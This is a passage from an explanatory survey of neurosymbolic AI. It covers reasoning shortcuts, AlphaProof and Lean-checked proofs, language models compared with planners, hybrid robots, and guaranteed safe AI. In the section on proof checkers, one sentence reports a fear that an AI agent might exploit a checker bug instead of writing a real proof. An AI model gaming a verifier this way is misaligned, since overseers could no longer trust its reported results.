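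DeepProbLog also gives zero probability to any answer that contradicts its rules. However, it can require a lot of computation, because the number of combinations grows exponentially, from 100 for two digits to 10 billion for ten. DeepProbLog can often rewrite the sum over these combinations in a much more compact form, but in the worst case the calculation remains intractable.

### Right answers from wrong concepts

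The rules guarantee that the answer follows from the concepts, but not that the concepts match the picture. Suppose the label for two handwritten bits is whether they differ. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 will still label every pair correctly. For example, it will read 0 and 1 as 1 and 0, which also differ.

Marconato and colleagues call this a *reasoning shortcut*. Unlike an ordinary shortcut, which fails when a correlation in the data changes, this one would give correct answers for every possible pair of bits as long as the rule stayed the same.

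The main example is a self-driving car. Its rule is to stop for a pedestrian or a red light, and its training labels record only whether the car should stop. The network can learn a "red light" concept that also responds to pedestrians, because both lead to the same action. Engineers then reuse the network with an emergency rule that lets the car ignore red lights if no pedestrian is on the road.

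| On the road | Concept the network reports | Action under the original rule | Action in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | Red light | Stop (correct) | Go (correct) |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop (correct) | Go (wrong) |
| Both | Red light | Stop (correct) | Go (wrong) |

Both rules are sensible, and the program applies them perfectly. The car drives at the pedestrian because the network never reports one.

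The problem exists even before the rules change. When the car stops for a pedestrian, its explanation includes a red light that isn't there. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would also be worthless, because it would apply only to scenes where the network's "pedestrian" concept is active.

Marconato and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning agent that has to collect a gem and a pickaxe before going through a door. It can confuse the names of the two objects without doing worse at this task. The mistake becomes harmful when developers reuse the concepts for other tasks.

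### When reasoning shortcuts exist

Four things determine whether a task has reasoning shortcuts: the rules, the combinations of concepts in the training data, what the training objective rewards, and which concept assignments the network's architecture can represent. Marconato and colleagues combine them into a count:

number of shortcuts = number of concept assignments that fit all the training answers − 1

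The 1 is the correct assignment. The count covers only assignments that always turn the same true combination into the same reported one.

The rules matter because a shortcut is possible only when several combinations of concepts lead to the same answer. In the car example, three of the four combinations mean "stop": a pedestrian, a red light, or both. If the network can assign each of these to any of the three, 3³ = 27 assignments fit, and 26 of them are shortcuts. If the rules also require a third concept, a green light, before the car may go, seven of the eight combinations mean "stop" and there are 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts.

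More data helps only if it adds combinations that distinguish the concepts. Suppose a network for adding digits has just two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 1 and the 2 as a 4, and still get both sums right. Including the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out every such error. The first new example determines the value of the 5, which then determines the 4 and the 3, and the 3 determines the 2.

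Addition has no reasoning shortcuts when the training data contain all pairs of digits and one network reads each image separately. Two 7s must add up to 14, for example, and no other digit gives 14 when doubled. The car's original rule, by contrast, never requires the network to tell lights from pedestrians, even if the training data contain every combination of them.

In the two-bit example, a network that reads both bits together has 15 possible shortcuts, but one that applies the same reader to each bit separately has only one, the swap of 0 and 1. Changing the logical part of the system does not help in the same way, because DeepProbLog, logic tensor networks and similar designs all have the same shortcuts of the kind the formula counts.

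If the network has to learn the rules as well as the concepts, as in a concept bottleneck model without concept labels, wrong concepts and wrong rules can compensate for each other. These *joint reasoning shortcuts* can be far more numerous than the shortcuts that exist when the rules are given, and labeling the concepts does not always lead the model to the right rules.

### Detecting and preventing them

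Accuracy on the task cannot reveal a reasoning shortcut, so researchers have built separate tests. The countrss tool in the rsbench benchmark collection estimates the number of shortcuts in a task before anyone trains a model. It expresses the counting problem as a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. To keep the calculation manageable, it assumes that the network processes the concepts separately.

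The best check after training is to compare the network's concepts with human labels. A measure called *concept collapse* shows whether the network has merged several combinations of concepts into one, as the car does with pedestrians and red lights. It does not detect swaps, such as reading 0 as 1 and 1 as 0. Without labels, researchers can train several networks on the same task and see whether their concepts agree. Disagreement is a warning sign, but the networks may also agree because they have all learned the same shortcut.

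Methods for preventing shortcuts differ mostly in how much human work they need:

| Method | What it requires | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts | Many human labels | The network may misread combinations without labels |
| Label a few typical examples of each concept | A small set of labels | Some concepts have no typical appearance |
| Train on several tasks at once | Answers for every task | The tasks may share a shortcut |
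| Add rules | An expert who can spot the ambiguity | Some rules, such as addition, cannot change |
| Rebuild the image from the concepts | Another network and more computation | It cannot detect swaps and is impractical for street scenes |
| Process each object separately | A way to locate the objects | It does not stop every confusion of concepts |
| Encourage the network to use all the concepts | Little extra computation | It offers no guarantee |

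Labeling concepts is the most direct method, but it can be very expensive. In the worst case, people have to label every combination of concepts. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, and many of them may be rare or dangerous to photograph. Using a large pretrained model as the labeler is cheaper, but these models still make mistakes on some basic visual concepts.

Training on a second task works only if that task distinguishes the concepts the network could confuse. For the examples 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, Marconato and colleagues propose also training the network on the products, 20 and 6. A network that swaps 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 would still get both sums and both products right, although they say that only the correct reading fits. Labelling which digit in each pair is larger would rule out the swap. Such a gap is easy to miss even with four digits, and it would be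 much harder to find in a large set of traffic rules.

Several of these methods work on digits and drawings of simple shapes. Researchers have also evaluated four methods on BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashcam images. One uses full concept labels, one uses a few typical examples, and two need no concept labels. None prevented every shortcut.

When developers can't remove the shortcuts, they can at least find out which concepts are unreliable. A single network trained in the usual way is often very confident about concepts it gets wrong. A method called bears instead trains a small group of networks, usually 5 to 10, and rewards them for finding different concepts that fit the same answers. In the driving task, one network might mistake pedestrians for red lights and another might do the reverse, while both recognize green lights correctly. Averaging their predictions gives low confidence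 for pedestrians and red lights but high confidence for green lights. People can then label only the uncertain concepts, so fewer labels are needed.

Language models have a similar problem when they write the symbolic part themselves. Marconato and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which models wrote both the concepts and the programs for a task. Some of the concepts did not match the input properly, but the programs still produced accurate answers.

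### A neural network overtakes a hybrid on video

Better explanations might justify a small loss of accuracy, but advocates of hybrids have also claimed that symbols make reasoning more accurate. Results on CLEVRER, a test that uses videos of simple objects colliding, once seemed to support this claim. Some of the test's questions are counterfactual, such as whether two objects would still have collided if a third had not been there. Early neural networks did much worse than NS-DR, a hybrid that uses neural networks to identify the objects and predict their motion, then answers each question with a symbolic program.

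In 2020, David Ding and colleagues at DeepMind built a purely neural model that outperformed NS-DR, even on the counterfactual questions. Their model uses attention to relate learned descriptions of the objects to one another and to the words of the question. One likely reason NS-DR did worse is that its program could reason only about the motion its neural part predicted, so an error in a ball's predicted path could lead to a wrong answer even when the logic was correct.

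*Reasoning in Computer Vision* (Sarkar, Yu and Idris, 2025) describes the trade-off more generally. People can trace the steps of symbolic visual reasoning, but it requires annotations, such as the outlines and attributes of objects, that are often hard to extract from pixels. Ding and colleagues' older result concerned accuracy, not whether people could follow the model's reasoning. It showed that the hybrid led early on CLEVRER because the competing neural models were weak, not because the task required symbols.

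## Neural networks paired with solvers, planners and proof checkers

A theorem written in a formal language already consists of symbols, so a program can reason about it without a network having to recognize them first. That recognition step probably limited NS-DR's performance on videos. In mathematics, the network can instead suggest proof steps, while the program checks each one exactly and rejects those that fail. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof finds proofs this way, using Lean as the proof checker.

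### How AlphaProof finds a proof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Suppose the task is to prove that for every whole number m there is a prime larger than m.

1. Lean displays the facts available so far and the goals that remain.
2. A neural network with 3 billion weights reads this display as text. It suggests several *tactics*, commands that move the proof forward, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. One suggestion might be to let p be the smallest prime factor of m! + 1, where m! is 1 × 2 × … × m.
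3. Lean runs each tactic. AlphaProof discards the ones that cause errors and keeps the new state that each of the others produces.
4. A search program chooses which state to extend next.
5. Some tactics split a goal into several. Here the proof must show that p is prime and that p is larger than m. Both are necessary, so the search favors whichever looks harder. If p were m or less, it would divide m!. It also divides m! + 1, so it would have to divide 1, which is impossible.
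6. When no goals remain, Lean's *kernel*, a small program that every proof has to pass, checks the whole proof again. A further check confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

In simplified form, the search in step 4 picks the tactic with the highest score:

score = Q + c · P · √N / (k + 1)

Q is 1 when the proof seems to need only one more step, and falls toward 0 as the estimated number of remaining steps grows. P is based on the probability that the network gave the tactic, N is how often the search has tried any tactic from this state, and k is how often it has tried this one. The factor c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried the tactic the network rated most probable nine times and no other tactic. If that tactic has Q = 0.5 and P = 0.6, its score is 0.5 + 0.6 × 3/10 = 0.68. If another has Q = 0.4 and P = 0.1, its score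 is 0.4 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.70, so the search tries it next.

People have written few formal proofs for a network to learn from. After pretraining on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, AlphaProof's network could imitate only about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's main library. A language model therefore translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, including many versions of each problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them, and training made the steps of successful attempts more likely. Even mistranslated problems were useful practice, because Lean could still check proofs of them.

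The checker thus made up for a shortage of human examples, but this took about 80,000 days of processor time. Hubert and colleagues did not train a purely neural system on the same problems, so nobody knows how much data Lean saved.

### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean's check guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean's subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The equation (a − b) + b = a is therefore false for a = 3 and b = 5, although it is true in ordinary algebra. Someone who translated a problem into Lean without noticing this could correctly prove a different theorem from the one they intended.

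Such errors are common when a language model does the translating. Hubert and colleagues had Lean experts judge their translator on 50 typical Olympiad problems. It translated 60% of them correctly on the first attempt, but only a third of the combinatorics problems.

The checker can also contain mistakes. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people briefly found more of them in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Some feared that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. Lean's developers have since encouraged people to write independent checkers, 36 of which now appear in a public comparison. Breitner also wrote one, con-leche, which has a formal proof of correctness.

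The network also stays opaque, so a reader can confirm that m! + 1 solves the problem without learning why the network suggested it.

### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry system, AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

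Experts translated the problems into Lean by hand. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, so the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then took two to three days to solve each of three problems, training on variants of the problem as it worked, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six.

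Language models did better a year later without Lean. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points at the 2025 Olympiad, enough for gold, by writing proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. People still had to grade the proofs. The problems were different and the models had improved since the previous year, so the scores do not isolate the effect of Lean, but they show that a network could reason at this level without a formal checker.

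Grading by hand would have been hopeless for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026, as about 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day on four grounds:

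- The formal statement is correct. It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- Two independent tools found that the theorem proved is exactly the one in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of the four concern the statement, which can mislead even when the proof is correct. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is an easy case, because mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for more than a century.

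Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check that also found no errors. On November 25, a team at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, and six checkers accepted it. Mathematicians therefore knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true before they could follow the reasons. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, a 265-page draft written with the help of AI models, still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

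Lean had played a similar role in September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI fully formulated its results in Lean. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related questions, held back one result because its Lean verification had not finished.

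### Whether these proofs support the case for hybrids

All of this work except the 2025 Olympiad proofs is neurosymbolic in the broad sense that Chiatti and colleagues use. AlphaProof clearly meets Mättas, Järv and Tammet's narrower definition too, since Lean is directly involved in its learning, supplying every state the network sees and every reward. Claude's proof is harder to classify. Getting 17 million lines to compile takes many rounds of errors and corrections, so Lean must have guided some of the work, but the main mathematical ideas may have come from the model's reasoning in ordinary text.

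The 2025 Olympiad is strong evidence against the claim, made by advocates of hybrids, that neural networks cannot reason well through many steps without a symbolic component. Advocates also claim that exact checking makes a network's output trustworthy. The Riemann proof supports this about as strongly as any single case could, because mathematicians accepted it within a day even though no person had read it.

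### Language models against planners

Researchers long considered planning, too, unsuitable for language models alone. A classical *planner* is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. Each action has preconditions and effects. For example, driving a truck from Paris to London requires that the truck be in Paris and that the two cities be connected, and the effect is that the truck is in London. A program can easily check any proposed plan by going through it one action at a time.

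*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models and planners on 360 new problems in eight domains, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. The models could not use tools, and a separate program checked their plans. The planners had 30 minutes per problem. In a second round, the researchers replaced every name with a random string, so that a model could not rely on what a word like "truck" usually means.

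| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini may have solved some of the problems with random names from memory, since it often recognized the underlying puzzle in four of the domains. In the other four, it never recognized the puzzle but still solved 134 problems with random names, compared with 141 with ordinary names. This is good evidence that it can plan by following the stated rules.

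Planners still have important advantages. They often find a plan within seconds on one processor core, while the language models need large clusters of chips. Corrêa and colleagues say that planners also remain decisively ahead at finding the shortest possible plan, which this test did not require.

The two kinds of system also fail on different problems. In a sandwich-making domain, Gemini solved 44 of 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 23, but in a planetary rover domain, Gemini solved only 16 of 45 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Someone who knew in advance which system to use in each domain would have solved 279 problems, 34 more than Gemini alone. The models in the table are no longer the strongest, so the gain from adding a planner may now be smaller.

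### A household agent that can choose only possible actions

Those problems came as formal descriptions, but a robot has to work out its situation from camera images. Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, built an agent for simulated household tasks that separates working out the situation from solving the problem.

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, first explores the rooms. It might open the fridge and record that the apple is inside. A control program accepts such a fact only if several viewpoints or a successful interaction support it. A language model then writes a plan, while a second program applies rules about what each action requires and changes. If the fridge is closed, this program gives zero probability to any word that would complete a command to take the apple out. Once the plan includes opening the fridge, the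 program allows that command. A search like AlphaProof's compares the plans that remain.

The table shows the share of tasks completed in two simulators, VirtualHome and ALFWorld. The last four systems started with the facts the hybrid had gathered by exploring.

| System | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid with Qwen3.5-4B | 94.5% | 90.3% |
| Hybrid with Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 97.8% |
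| Hybrid with Qwen3.5-27B | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, acting directly from images | 62.5% | 26.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, acting directly from images | 91.0% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, planning alone | 61.0% | 15.4% |
| Same, with extended reasoning | 59.0% | 16.9% |
| Same, with rules but no search | 98.5% | 32.3% |
| Same, with search but no rules | 99.0% | 29.2% |

In VirtualHome, either the rules or the search was enough. In ALFWorld, where tasks can take up to 30 actions, the agent needed both. The rules kept the search from wasting time on impossible plans, and without the search, the model chose actions that were possible but did not reach the goal.

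The systems that acted directly from images are weaker evidence, because they lacked the control program that tracked which places the agent had already inspected. Gemini-3-Flash was also not Google's strongest model. The most informative missing comparison is with a frontier model that plans alone from the same facts and rules. Such a model might do far better than Qwen, judging by Gemini 3.1 Pro's results against planners.

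The rules guarantee that an agent can carry out every plan it produces, provided that they describe the household correctly and the vision-language model has identified the right objects. Most failures occurred because the agent applied correct rules to wrong facts about the objects, as happens with reasoning shortcuts. About 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks failed because the agent had missed an object or had its location wrong, and 1% because it had the facts but did not reach the goal. A typical mistake was overlooking a fork that blended into a tabletop.

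### Towers of Hanoi with a robot arm

Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Is Not Right*, compared a hybrid with π0, a neural network that controlled every movement itself. π0 is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. The hybrid used a planner to choose the moves and small neural networks to carry them out. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, in which a simulated robot arm moves a stack of blocks, one block at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one. A second version of π0 received a perfect plan, one instruction at a time.

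| | Hybrid | π0 | π0 with a perfect plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 50 | 300 | 300 |
| Training energy, megajoules | 0.85 | 68.5 | 64.9 |
| Success on a single move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Success with three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Success with four blocks, not in training | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy per three-block attempt, kilojoules | 0.83 | 7.96 | 6.94 |

On three blocks, the hybrid won mainly because it picked up and placed blocks more reliably, rather than because it planned better. The puzzle takes seven moves. If each succeeds 87% of the time, all seven succeed with probability 0.87⁷, or 38%, which is close to π0's actual 34%. The hybrid's 99% per move gives 93%, close to its actual 95%. Duggan and colleagues also observed that π0 failed mostly through inaccurate movements, and that giving it a perfect plan did not help.

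The hybrid's movements were more accurate partly because a separate detector located each block and reported its position relative to the gripper. The detector is a form of built-in structure, but it doesn't do symbolic reasoning. Planning mattered more with four blocks, where both versions of π0 seemed to repeat the movements they had learned for three. The hybrid had learned the puzzle's rules from demonstrations of single moves, with some human labels, so its planner could handle the four-block puzzle.

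The saving in training energy holds for anyone who starts with a pretrained π0, but the figures exclude the energy used to pretrain it. The experiment covers only one simulated puzzle, which suits a planner unusually well, and a neural network that gripped the blocks more reliably could close much of the gap on the three-block version.

Other robot hybrids show gains that have little to do with reasoning. In *SkipVLA* (Agrawal, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a neural network did the grasping and placing while a conventional motion planner moved the arm through empty space. The robot finished tasks up to 2.5 times as fast and used less than half the computing energy, but its success rate stayed the same. Zhu and colleagues' hybrid outperformed its underlying network, but part of that lead may likewise come from practice on its own successful attempts rather than from its plan.

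Some proposals have not been fully tested. In *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a robot they designed to follow an explicit graph of steps. So far they have tested only a visual aid that marks where the robot should act, and they say the complete system still needs evaluation.

### The bitter lesson

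Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* is the best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI. Sutton wrote that researchers had done this repeatedly since the 1950s, and that general methods using more computation kept overtaking the systems they built. He singled out two such methods, search and learning. In a 2025 Nature article reprinted by Scientific American, Sutton's doubts about adding symbols rest on his view that the lesson "still applies to today's AI".

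The planning scores fit this view well. Language models went from solving none of the problems to beating the best planner, without anyone writing planning rules for them. AlphaProof also fits, though less obviously, because people wrote Lean's rules by hand. But those rules only determine which steps are valid. AlphaProof learned which steps are promising from millions of attempts, and it combines this learning with search. One of Sutton's examples was the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, which is a symbolic method. The lesson is therefore a better argument against hand-written strategies than against symbols in general.

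The household agent is harder to reconcile with Sutton's essay. With hand-written rules and a search, a model with 4 billion weights beat one with 27 billion that acted directly from images, by 32 points in one simulator and 63 in the other. Sutton could reply that his essay is about which methods win over many years, and that these rules cover only two simulators.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, raised a different doubt, calling neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. This overstates a real difficulty. Gradient descent needs an error that it can reduce gradually, while a proof step is either valid or invalid. AlphaProof gets around this with reinforcement learning, which requires only a signal showing which attempts succeeded, and DeepProbLog by calculating with probabilities. However, AlphaProof's solution works only where a program can reliably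 judge success.

Gary Marcus tends to present the dispute as a battle that hybrids are now winning. The Riemann proof and the household agent support his view that exact tools make networks more reliable. But he also describes neurosymbolic AI as "a very large universe", a definition so broad that nearly any success by a language model that runs code counts as a victory for hybrids. Comparing the same model with and without the symbolic part, as Albinhassan and colleagues did in their tests, is more useful. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling considers the whole argument a distraction from building what works.

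### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of checking from mathematics to the behavior of powerful AI systems. If a proof covered every situation, nobody would need millions of clean tests to rule out a rare disaster. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a design with three parts:

- A *world model* describes how the AI system's actions affect the world, including how uncertain those effects are.
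- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model.

The AI system can remain an opaque network, because the proof is about what it does. Albinhassan and colleagues' agent works like a very small version of this design. Its rules about actions serve as the world model, the specification is that every action must be possible, and the program that blocks forbidden words enforces that requirement.

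Critics mainly object that the physical world is too hard to model and that safety is too hard to specify. A proof about the household agent's plan says nothing about a fork that the agent never saw, or about a child who walks into the kitchen, if the model has no children in it. The effect of such gaps on a guarantee is easy to calculate:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm, if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong)

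Suppose a proof limits the first term to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. The overall limit is then about 1%, and a better proof can't lower it. Writing the specification may be harder still. Hubert and colleagues' translator got 40% of Olympiad problems wrong on the first attempt, even though those problems have exact meanings, unlike an instruction such as "Do not harm anyone".

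A defender can answer that a world model does not have to include everything. It can be cautious, for example by assuming that a person might step out from behind any obstacle, and experts can read and criticize it, which they cannot do with a network's weights. This works best for narrow systems that engineers already know how to model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took that approach in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program set up under Dalrymple to develop the tools and try them in areas such as energy networks.

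Proofs of correctness are more promising for software than for anything physical, because a programming language's rules determine exactly what a program does. Breitner could therefore prove that con-leche works correctly, but nobody can prove the same about a kitchen robot.
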